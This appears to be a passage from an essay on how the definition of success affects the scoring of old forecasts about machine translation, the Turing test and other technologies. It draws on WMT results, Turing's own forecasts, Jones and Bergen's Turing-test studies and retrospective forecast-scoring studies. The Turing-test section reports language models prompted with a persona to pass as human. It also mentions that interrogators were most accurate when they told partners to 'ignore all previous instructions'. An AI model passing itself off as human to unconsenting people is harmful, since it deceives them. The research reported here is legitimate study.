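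| What the judges compared | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When judges rated single sentences for accuracy, the machine translations led by 9 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The human translations led by 15 points when the judges rated whole articles. A judge who reads one sentence at a time cannot notice when a translation is inconsistent from one sentence to the next. In one article, the machine translation used three different names for the same phone service, each acceptable on its own. Even in single sentences, the judges preferred the human translations for fluency, which Microsoft's raters had not scored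 separately.

Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way found a different problem with the test in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). About half of the "Chinese" sentences were English news that translators had put into Chinese for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate back. The judges preferred the human translations of sentences originally written in Chinese, but found no significant difference between machine and human on the sentences that came from English. Professional translators also saw a larger gap than other judges did.

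Bar-Hillel's definition could not have settled this dispute, because everyone involved was already comparing a machine with qualified translators. They disagreed about who should judge, how much text the judges should see and where the text should come from, none of which he had specified.

### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

The results of 2018 are now history. Microsoft's system was built for one language pair, while general-purpose language models now translate between many. The main public comparison is an annual contest held by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, gave their verdict in the subtitle, "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". (An LLM is a large language model.)

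For the following year's contest, the organisers deliberately picked harder texts and supplied documents of several paragraphs, which deals with the main objection to Microsoft's test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems on 30 language pairs, and people judged the output for half of the pairs. WMT (2026) planned to have people directly compare translations from every system except obviously bad ones.

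Annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49.1 per cent of the errors as major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). So the systems still make serious mistakes on hard text, but these figures do not show whether people would have made fewer.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), another paper from the contest, describes an automatic judge that ranked the entries in each language pair. Machine drafts corrected by people came first or second in every pair, with a mean rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had a mean rank of 13.3. If the ranking is right, machines now translate better than people working from scratch, but people can still improve machine drafts. The judge may instead have ranked translations higher for staying close to the structure of the original. FACET's developers had no human ratings to test which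 explanation was right.

Easier tests no longer separate the best systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes an older WMT test set covering 55 languages and dialects as mostly "solved". Researchers have responded by collecting translation failures. Bar-Hillel had proposed something similar in 1960, when he offered to write Russian sentences that any program then in prospect would turn into gibberish or, worse, into something meaningful but wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale, with 3,456 examples in 109 languages from 307 contributors.

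One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word that means a female nurse, although the men's record shows that the nurses are men. As with the box in the pen, the translator has to combine the words with a fact about the world, here that men hold men's records. The models presumably have that information, so these failures come from not using it rather than lacking it.

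Bar-Hillel's standard concerned averages, so such examples cannot show that machines fall short of it. Zouhar and colleagues say that the collection does not represent a typical user's experience, and they mention that some researchers claim parity with non-professional translators in widely used languages. The collection supports a stricter reading of the standard, in which a machine must also avoid mistakes that no competent person would make.

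### How much of the miss the definition explains

The table gives the timing error of Dostert's forecast at each level of success, measured from 1959, the later of his two dates. Using his three-year date instead would add two years to every figure. Bar-Hillel's "altogether" means never, and the error of such a forecast can't be measured in years, so the last column gives a verdict instead.

| Level of success | Year | Dostert's timing error | Bar-Hillel's "altogether" |
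|---|---|---|---|
| Rough reading of scientific Russian | 1965 | +6 | Not affected, since he allowed for low quality |
| Publishable weather bulletins | 1977 | +18 | Not refuted, since the subject was so narrow |
| Free, rough translation of web pages | 1997 | +38 | Not affected, for the same reason as rough reading |
| Parity on isolated news sentences | 2018 | +59 | Wrong, 58 years later |
| A qualified translator's reliability on any ordinary text, in any major language | Not by December 2026 | More than +67 | Not yet refuted |

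The range of qualifying dates is at least 61 years and still growing, compared with 10 years for the chess championship and 5 for piloted, controlled flight. Bar-Hillel's weaker forecast, that the goal was out of reach for the foreseeable future, was right under any definition that required a machine to translate general text as well as a human translator.

Dostert's forecast was too early under every definition. Even the most lenient date came eleven years after he spoke, more than twice the longest wait he had mentioned. The choice of definition therefore can't explain why he missed, but it does affect whether he missed by 6 years or by more than 67. By the standard he set out in 1955, he was at least 18 years too early and probably about 40 or more, because raw output in 1965 did not consist of clear, complete statements and METEO handled only one pair of languages and one subject.

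The definition would also have mattered to a more careful forecaster. Suppose that in 1954 a forecaster had thought two definitions equally likely to prevail, with mean dates of 1977 and 2018 and a standard deviation of 20 years for each. Uncertainty about the definition would then account for about 420 of a total variance of 820, or just over half, compared with less than 2 per cent for flight. Later surveys of AI researchers reduced this problem with questions about narrower translation tasks.

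Dostert was optimistic because he extrapolated from sentences chosen to suit the machine. Bar-Hillel explained why early progress was misleading. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if a dictionary offers two or more meanings for many of the words. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 3⁴, or 81, renderings remain. The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the renderings, but the four hardest words are still ambiguous. Bar-Hillel warned that the last part of the work would take many times the effort of the first.

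The lack of a fixed standard of quality may have indirectly made forecasts less accurate, because it allowed a demonstration on 250 words to pass as evidence about scientific literature. A standard that required tests on text the researchers had not written might have exposed the problem sooner. But ALPAC managed with the loose word "useful", because the committee looked at how well people could read ordinary output and what it cost. Bar-Hillel had the most precise definition of anyone, yet he ruled out for ever something that researchers would claim to have achieved within sixty years.

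Victor Yngve, who worked on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He thought it depended on basic knowledge that nobody yet had, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would obtain it. He didn't say how good the translations would be, but he was right about the missing knowledge. Unlike Dostert, he didn't name a year on the basis of a successful demonstration.

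## Conversational tests from Turing's forecast to the present

Arguments over machine translation were partly about who should judge it and how much text the judges should see. When Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, forecast that machines would be able to pass for people in conversation, he addressed similar questions by naming a kind of judge, a time limit and a pass mark. People still disagree about whether a machine met the forecast in 2014 or about ten years later, and about what that result means.

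### Turing's two dates

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. People now call this the Turing test and usually play it with one machine and one person of either sex.

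In 1950, Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would identify the players correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. A machine would therefore have to fool interrogators at least 30 per cent of the time by about 2000.

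*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70 per cent and the five minutes are part of Turing's forecast, not his test. A machine could meet the forecast and still lose more than two games in three. To pass the test, it must fool the interrogator as often as men do in the original game, and Turing gave no figure for that. If men succeed in 20 per cent of games, a machine that also succeeds in 20 per cent passes the test but falls short of the forecast.

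In January 1952 Turing discussed the test on BBC radio with three other academics. One of them, the mathematician Max Newman, asked when a machine would stand any chance with "no questions barred". Turing replied that it would take at least 100 years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot. The broadcast, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), also changed the rules by replacing the single interrogator with a jury. The jury judges many times and sometimes faces a real man instead of a machine, and the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

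Turing may have become more pessimistic in the two years between the forecasts, but they do not contradict each other. The first concerned a machine that interrogators would usually identify as a machine, and the second concerned one that could hold its own. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. On this reading, Turing gave dates at least 52 years apart for two levels of success.

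### Contests and a bet

In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest first held in 1991, a panel of expert judges tested chatbots. The organisers awarded a smaller prize every year but never the grand prize for a convincing pass, and the contest ended in 2020, according to Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In 2008 the program Elbot fooled three of twelve judges in five-minute conversations, one judge short of exceeding the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast.

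Another program passed that mark in June 2014, at an event the University of Reading organised at the Royal Society in London. "Eugene Goostman" posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and ignorance, and it fooled 10 of 30 judges in five minutes. The organisers applied the pass mark from Turing's forecast to his test and announced that the program had passed the Turing test. Proudfoot denies that it passed, although she notes that Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks".

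Fooling 10 of 30 judges is weak evidence even for the forecast alone. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 51 per cent, and the program would have fallen short of Turing's 30 per cent if it had fooled two fewer judges.

The most detailed rules are in a bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had forecast a computer chess champion by 1998. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) stakes $20,000, for charity, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil says one will, but Kapor argued that a computer would lack the bodily experience and feelings that people draw on when they talk.

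KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three human rivals by text message, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

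A computer that nobody could tell from a person might still fail. Suppose each judge picks one of the four candidates at random as the machine. Each judge then calls the computer human with probability 3/4, and the chance that at least two of the three do so is

3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 54/64, or about 84 per cent.

The ranking is harder. If the rankings are random too, the computer passes the ranking at least half the time, but it can still land in the bottom half by chance.

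Despite this detail, the clairvoyant would still have questions. The rules require at least three trials per session but do not specify whether the computer must pass one, most or all of them, or how expert the judges should be. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, has to settle these points.

| Version | Length | Judges | Human rivals | What counts as success |
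|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 forecast | 5 minutes | Average interrogators | One | Fooling at least 30% |
| The 1952 broadcast | Not stated | A jury with no experts on machines | A man, some of the time | Fooling a "considerable proportion" |
| Loebner Prize | Varied by year | Expert panel | Several | A convincing pass, never achieved |
| Goostman event, 2014 | 5 minutes | Thirty people | One at a time | Fooling at least 30% |
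| Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | 2 hours per candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | Three | Fooling two judges and ranking well |

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Language models quickly changed the results. *Who are you?* describes a 2023 online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a machine, players were right only 60 per cent of the time. That is below Turing's 70 per cent, though they had two minutes rather than his five.

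Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran more controlled tests. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, less often than real people (67 per cent) but more often than ELIZA (22 per cent), a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

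*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) moved to Turing's three-party game, which lets the interrogator compare a person and a machine directly. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer test. In the five-minute studies, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns as interrogator and as human rival. The interrogator exchanged messages with both partners at once on a split screen, then chose the one that seemed human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

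Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
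|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | Not tested |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at picking out the person. Both models passed with the persona, and neither passed in both groups without it. As with Microsoft's definition of parity in translation, a small sample makes it easier to pass, which matters for LLaMa's 45 per cent among the students. GPT-4.5's pass did not depend on a small sample, since interrogators in the two groups combined chose it over the real person in 73 per cent of games.

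That figure is oddly high for a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human, because an interrogator who knew the result could have reversed every verdict and been right 73 per cent of the time. A trader on the prediction market *AGI When?* objected that nobody should be right less than half the time, since anyone can guess at random. But interrogators received no feedback, so they could not learn that their idea of a human was wrong. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, and that a machine can seem more human than most of them.

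The fifteen-minute study used 205 new participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators mistook ELIZA and LLaMa for the human less often than online participants had in five-minute games, but they still identified the real person less than half the time when the alternative was GPT-5 or LLaMa.

Few interrogators were adversarial. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but they rarely did either. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models had learned from so much text about subjects such as love and weather. This result counts against Kapor's expectation that a computer would fail for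 lack of such experience. Jones and Bergen suggest that experts, or people with practice and a financial incentive, might do better, although participants who knew more about language models were no more accurate.

### Where the bet stands

The bet was still open in late 2026. The longest of Jones and Bergen's tests lasted fifteen minutes, an eighth of the time the bet allows for each candidate. The final session is due in 2029, but either side can call an earlier one if it raises the money. In September 2026 Kurzweil still expected his forecast to come true around 2029, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

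Other forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil. Traders in the market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60 per cent chance in July 2025. That October, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a probability of 85 per cent on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The median answer to another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029, which implies a chance of only a little over half by the end of that year. Either the forecasters think the bet's rules are easier to satisfy than a "long, informed, adversarial" test, or different people answered the two Metaculus questions.

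### Timing errors

The 1952 forecast gave only an earliest date, 2052, so the errors in its column are minimums.

| Level of success | Year | Error of the 1950 forecast | Error of the 1952 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of judges fooled in 5 minutes (Goostman) | 2014 | +14 | Too lenient to count |
| Judged human about half the time, one partner (GPT-4) | 2024 | +24 | At least 28 years too late |
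| Chosen over a real person at least half the time (GPT-4.5) | 2025 | +25 | At least 27 years too late |
| Two-hour interviews under the bet's rules | Not by December 2026 | More than +26 | Not yet known |

GPT-4's test is closest in form to the 1952 version, in which the jury meets one partner at a time. The qualifying dates span 11 years for the five-minute tests, and at least 12 if the bet's rules count.

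Turing's forecast was too early for the lenient definition and too late for the strict one. He expected machines to meet the two definitions at least 52 years apart, but the gap was about ten years. Similarly, in chess, Don Wedding expected a match victory to come 24 years after a single win, but it came 15 months after.

This affects how much the definition seemed to matter. Suppose a forecaster in 1952 thought the two definitions equally likely to prevail, used Turing's dates as the means, and gave each a standard deviation of 20 years. The choice of definition would then have accounted for 676 of a total variance of 1,076, or 63 per cent. If the means had been 11 years apart, the actual gap between the five-minute results, it would have accounted for 7 per cent.

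Turing's forecast for 2000 was wrong because he underestimated the task. He thought 10⁹ binary digits would be enough to play the game, and noted that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years could write the program, since at 300 days a year they would produce 9 × 10⁸ digits.

Turing was right about the hardware, since an ordinary home computer had that much storage by 2000. But LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times the storage he had in mind. A smaller model might also pass, but if the storage figure is part of the forecast, LLaMa and other models of its size have not fulfilled it. Turing did suggest building a machine that learned like a child, but his calculation assumed that programmers would write the program, and nobody wrote LLaMa's parameters by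 hand.

ELIZA, which would fit easily into 10⁹ digits, came surprisingly close to 30 per cent. Online participants chose it as the human in 27 per cent of the five-minute games, and with only 73 games, its true rate could well have been above 30 per cent. It fooled the students and the participants in the fifteen-minute study much less often.

### What a pass was supposed to show

Turing did not offer his test as a definition of thinking, and he said on the radio that he did not want to give one. He had accepted in 1950 that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would fail the test. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, concludes that Turing arguably meant passing to be sufficient but not necessary for thinking. Many readers expected that any machine that passed would at least be thinking. Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, the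 text of a talk first given in 1995, wrote that passing "signifies the possession of human-level intelligence".

By 2025 few experts still held that view. In *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, Ball reports that speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper agreed almost unanimously that the test was meaningless and always had been. To people who had heard for decades that this was the test of machine intelligence, it could look as if critics had changed the standard as soon as a machine met it. Four scholars at UC San Diego argue that current language models already count as AGI by reasonable standards. They also ask why this conclusion provokes such strong reactions, according to Johnson's report for the university.

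The complaint that skeptics changed the standard is fair against anyone who accepted the test until a machine passed it, but not against people who had already published their objections. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in a complete table of possible conversations, which few people would call thinking. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed in 2002 on two-hour interviews, when no program was close to passing, so requiring two hours now does not change the standard.

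The early objection that an unthinking machine could pass Turing's test by using a look-up table is a bad one. The table is impossible to build, because even a conversation of 100 characters, with 30 possible symbols for each, has about 10¹⁴⁸ versions. Copeland replies that the objection shows only that an unthinking machine could pass in some imaginary world, whereas Turing needed the test to work in this one.

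Jones and Bergen's results provide a better reason to doubt the test. GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games with the minimal prompt and 73 per cent with the persona. The instructions changed the model's manner but not its knowledge. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to work out what appearing humanlike would require. Interrogators were also especially accurate when they judged a partner to be human because it did not know something. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought it was too rude to be an AI.

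Turing had foreseen part of this. In one of his sample exchanges, the machine declines to write a sonnet, then takes thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100.

Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone cannot explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in about half its games. ELIZA's poor results support this. The test detects a difference between GPT-4.5 and ELIZA, but that difference could be fluent conversation. *RogueAI* (2026) argues that the test depended on fluent, appropriate text being rare and a sign of thought, and that such text is now everywhere.

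Defenders can also blame how people run the test. Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess, and a determined interrogator could explore these much further in two hours than people do in five minutes of small talk. But a harder test isn't necessarily a better measure of intelligence. Exposing a machine by typing nonsense shows that it isn't human but doesn't show that it can't think. A machine that knows far more than any person would also have to hide that for the full two hours.

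GPT-4.5's result was less misleading than Deep Blue's in chess. Deep Blue could only choose moves, whereas GPT-4.5 could also have written the sonnet and attempted the chess problem. Readers who expected a machine that passed the test to have broad abilities were largely right, even though interrogators seldom tested those abilities.

Turing also predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2025 the speakers at the Royal Society still disputed that machines think. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of them, said that "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence". If such people count as educated opinion, Turing's forecast is more than 26 years too early. Scoring it would probably require a poll, although Turing called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to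 settle whether machines think.

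## What large samples of scored forecasts show

Several researchers have scored hundreds of old forecasts. Samples this large can help show how often a missing definition leads to a bad forecast, which famous cases can't. A few of the researchers also rated how much they had to interpret each forecast to score it. If vague wording made forecasts less accurate, the forecasts that needed the most interpretation should come true least often.

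### Two early collections

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened. Fewer than half had come true, even by a generous standard that included predictions still in the process of coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself, which fits H. G. Wells's record on flight. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

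In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to rate them. As Muehlhauser (2017) describes the method, scores of 1 and 2 were for predictions that had come true (1 if truly remarkable, 2 if good), 3 meant "not yet", and 4 or 5 meant a plain mistake. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

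The judges agreed most about forecasts with a plain meaning, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least about ambiguous ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Under Albright's rule, a forecast counted as inaccurate if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth read it more strictly and gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. The 3 could be offset if another judge thought the forecast remarkable enough for a 1. Some forecasts may have failed only because the judges read them differently.

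Vague wording did not always matter, though. One of the four worst-rated forecasts was for "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, and two others were about human hibernation. The meaning of "reasonably effective" is debatable, but the judges evidently thought nothing had come close.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He admits that the book is ambiguous about to what extent they were trying to forecast.

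### Rating the degree of interpretation

The US Department of Defense started the largest scoring effort because it wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. It hired the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published the results of the first round, which covered about 300 technology forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than those from other sources but had similar success rates.

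This is evidence against the idea that loose wording goes with inaccuracy, but it isn't strong. Government documents may differ from company reports or academic papers in many ways besides wording, and an advantage in one respect could hide a disadvantage in another.

A second round in 2012 was larger. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific and complete enough to assess, and could verify 1,055.

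Open Philanthropy paid for the third round, which covered long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, scored forecasts of ten or more years from 16 documents on technology, population, energy, the economy, the environment and natural resources. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 verifiable forecasts, 152 (35 per cent) succeeded.

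The researchers also used a five-point scale to rate how much interpretation each forecast had needed. They rated 22 per cent as "no interpretation", 37 per cent as "little", 37 per cent as "moderate", 4 per cent as "a lot" and none as "all interpretation". The table shows the eight documents with the most verified forecasts.

| Document | Method | Verified forecasts | Needed moderate or a lot of interpretation | Succeeded |
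|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | Numerical trends | 28 | 79% | 68% |
| Gordon and Helmer, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* | Expert opinion | 61 | 46% | 16% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* | Qualitative trends | 37 | 44% | 41% |
| UN report on urban and rural population | Numerical trends | 40 | 43% | 43% |
| *The Global 2000 Report to the President* | Models | 49 | 41% | 37% |
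| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | Scenarios | 32 | 40% | 38% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* | Scenarios | 76 | 38% | 25% |
| UN report on the world economy to 2000 | Models | 38 | 24% | 39% |

In eight of the 16 documents, at least 40 per cent of the forecasts needed a moderate amount or a lot of interpretation. In those eight, 103 of 270 verified forecasts succeeded (38 per cent), compared with 49 of 161 (30 per cent) in the other eight. Forecasts in the documents that needed more interpretation succeeded slightly more often, the opposite of what one would expect if loose wording made forecasts inaccurate.

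The difference is too fragile to support any conclusion. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, even if the forecasts in each document were independent of one another, which they weren't. The gap also depends on the cutoff between the two groups. Lowering it from 40 to 38 per cent moves *Facing the Future*, which has 38 per cent, into the other group, and both groups then have a success rate of 35 per cent.

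Gordon and Helmer's 1964 report for RAND is the main exception to the pattern. Nearly half its forecasts needed a moderate amount or a lot of interpretation, and Mullins gives its success rate as 16 per cent. Vagueness may not explain the low rate, because the report was also the only large set that came from polling experts, and it dealt with subjects as difficult as intelligent machines and general immunisation. *Outlook for Space*, whose forecasts extended numerical trends in space technology, needed far more interpretation and had four times the success rate.

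Comparing only documents that used the same method does not help either. Success rose with the share of forecasts needing interpretation among the three documents that extended numerical trends, but fell among the three largest that used models. A better test would compare loosely and precisely worded forecasts within the same document. The study's spreadsheet includes a rating for each forecast that would make this possible.

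### What the ratings measure

Even that comparison would be flawed, because the ratings measure more than vagueness. Mullins explains that they reflect how specific the forecast was, how specific the later evidence was, and how closely their wording matched. A clear forecast can therefore need a lot of interpretation if the evidence about it is poor.

NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology* predicted in two places that satellites observing the Earth would return 10¹³ bits of image data a day by 2000. The researchers scored these as two separate forecasts, and both failed. They rated one as needing moderate interpretation and the other as needing a lot, although both stated the same number and the wording of neither caused the difficulty. For the second, they had to infer from descriptions of particular satellites that none had reached that rate.

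A judge's reading can also make a loose forecast look better or worse than it was. The same NASA document predicted that between 1975 and 2000 the US space program would collect more data in space than it had in 1974. This almost certainly came true within a few years, but the researchers dated it to 1988, apparently because that was roughly the date of the source they found. The midpoint of the predicted period was 1987.5, so they recorded a forecast that could hardly have failed as a success with a timing error of half a year.

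Gordon and Helmer's experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka, which fits that description, dates from 1942. The researchers scoring the forecasts suspected that they had misunderstood this one, since the experts would hardly have predicted something that already existed. Their list of extreme errors nevertheless includes a 1964 expert forecast for 1984, presumably this one, whose fulfilment they dated to 1942. They scored it as a failure with a timing error of −42 years. That figure does not measure how well the experts predicted the weapon they had in mind.

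### The forecasts that nobody scored

A scoring study can include only forecasts that can be scored, so it tends to leave out the ones most relevant to the effect of vagueness. In Mullins, only 8 of the 769 forecasts collected were too vague or otherwise unsuitable to assess, but the researchers had already left out many others while reading the documents. According to their notes, they omitted most of the forecasts in *A Forecast of Space Technology*, many of them because the language was vague or relied on words such as "may" and "could".

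The researchers gave some of the remaining vague terms fixed definitions. "Soon" meant one to five years, "several" meant four to ten, "significant" meant more than 15 per cent and "substantial" meant more than 30 per cent. These definitions help researchers score forecasts consistently, but they don't show what the forecaster meant. The choice of threshold made no difference for NASA's prediction that space missions would need to transmit substantially less data in 2000 than in 1974, because they ended up transmitting vastly more.

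The researchers could verify only 57 per cent of the 761 forecasts they considered assessable. They ran out of time for some of the rest and could not find enough evidence for others. The success rate for the whole set therefore lies between 20 per cent, if all the unverified forecasts failed, and 63 per cent, if they all succeeded. Loosely worded forecasts are probably overrepresented among the unverified ones, since it is harder to find evidence for a claim whose meaning is unclear.

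Open Philanthropy also doubts that all the forecasts in the study deserved a verdict. It gives several examples from 1964:

- Between 1971 and 1991, people would be using a central data storage facility "with wide access". If thousands of users are enough, this happened decades earlier than if it takes billions.
- By 2000, automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A machine that could beat the world chess champion existed by then, but it could do nothing else.
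- Between 1972 and 1988, "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use. The forecast did not specify how accurate they had to be.

A precisely defined forecast can also be hard to check, because the right numbers may not be available when it comes due. One forecast from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15. Several other forecasts gave figures for gross national product, which fell out of favour in the 1990s, or for Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

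### Whether the forecasts beat guessing

Mullins concluded that all the forecasting methods were more accurate than an uninformed guess. The test behind this claim does not support it.

The imaginary guesser chooses a forecast length, t, at random between 1 and 36 years, and the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. With the 30 per cent allowance on each side, the guess covers 1 + 0.6t years, so its chance of success is

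(1 + 0.6t) / 59

This is about 12 per cent for a ten-year forecast and 32 per cent for a thirty-year one. The average over all lengths is about 21 per cent.

Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded in only 10 of 58 cases (17 per cent) in this test, which does not show that they beat guessing. Mullins counted them as better than guessing because their success rate was not significantly below that of a guess. But the test assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess and looked for evidence against that assumption, and finding none does not prove it. With only 58 forecasts, a method with a true success rate of 15 per cent would have passed about four times out of five. A test that can show a method beats guessing has to assume that it doesn't and look for evidence that it does. Expert opinion would fail such a test, while numerical trends, which succeeded 49 per cent of the time,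 would pass easily.

The 21 per cent benchmark is also questionable. It assumes that every event will happen within 59 years, but only 56 per cent of the events in the sample had happened. Allowing for that would reduce the guesser's success rate to about 12 per cent, so the experts would compare less badly. But a guess about dates is a poor standard for a forecast that space missions will collect more data than before. Open Philanthropy would rather compare old forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a simple extension of the existing trend, but hardly anyone recorded such baselines.

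The researchers also had to ignore how confident the forecasters were, so they treated any event with a stated probability of 60 per cent or more as one that the forecaster expected to happen. If six out of ten events happened, a forecaster who had given each a 60 per cent chance would have received the same score as one who had given each a 95 per cent chance, even though the first had judged the odds perfectly and the second was badly overconfident.

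Mullins also found that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis, 187 predicted events that had not happened. Many of these were presumably too optimistic, and leaving them out makes forecasters look more cautious than they were.

### Military forecasts for 2020

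Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a far more favourable result, an average accuracy of 0.76 out of 1. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists gave 637 ratings on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

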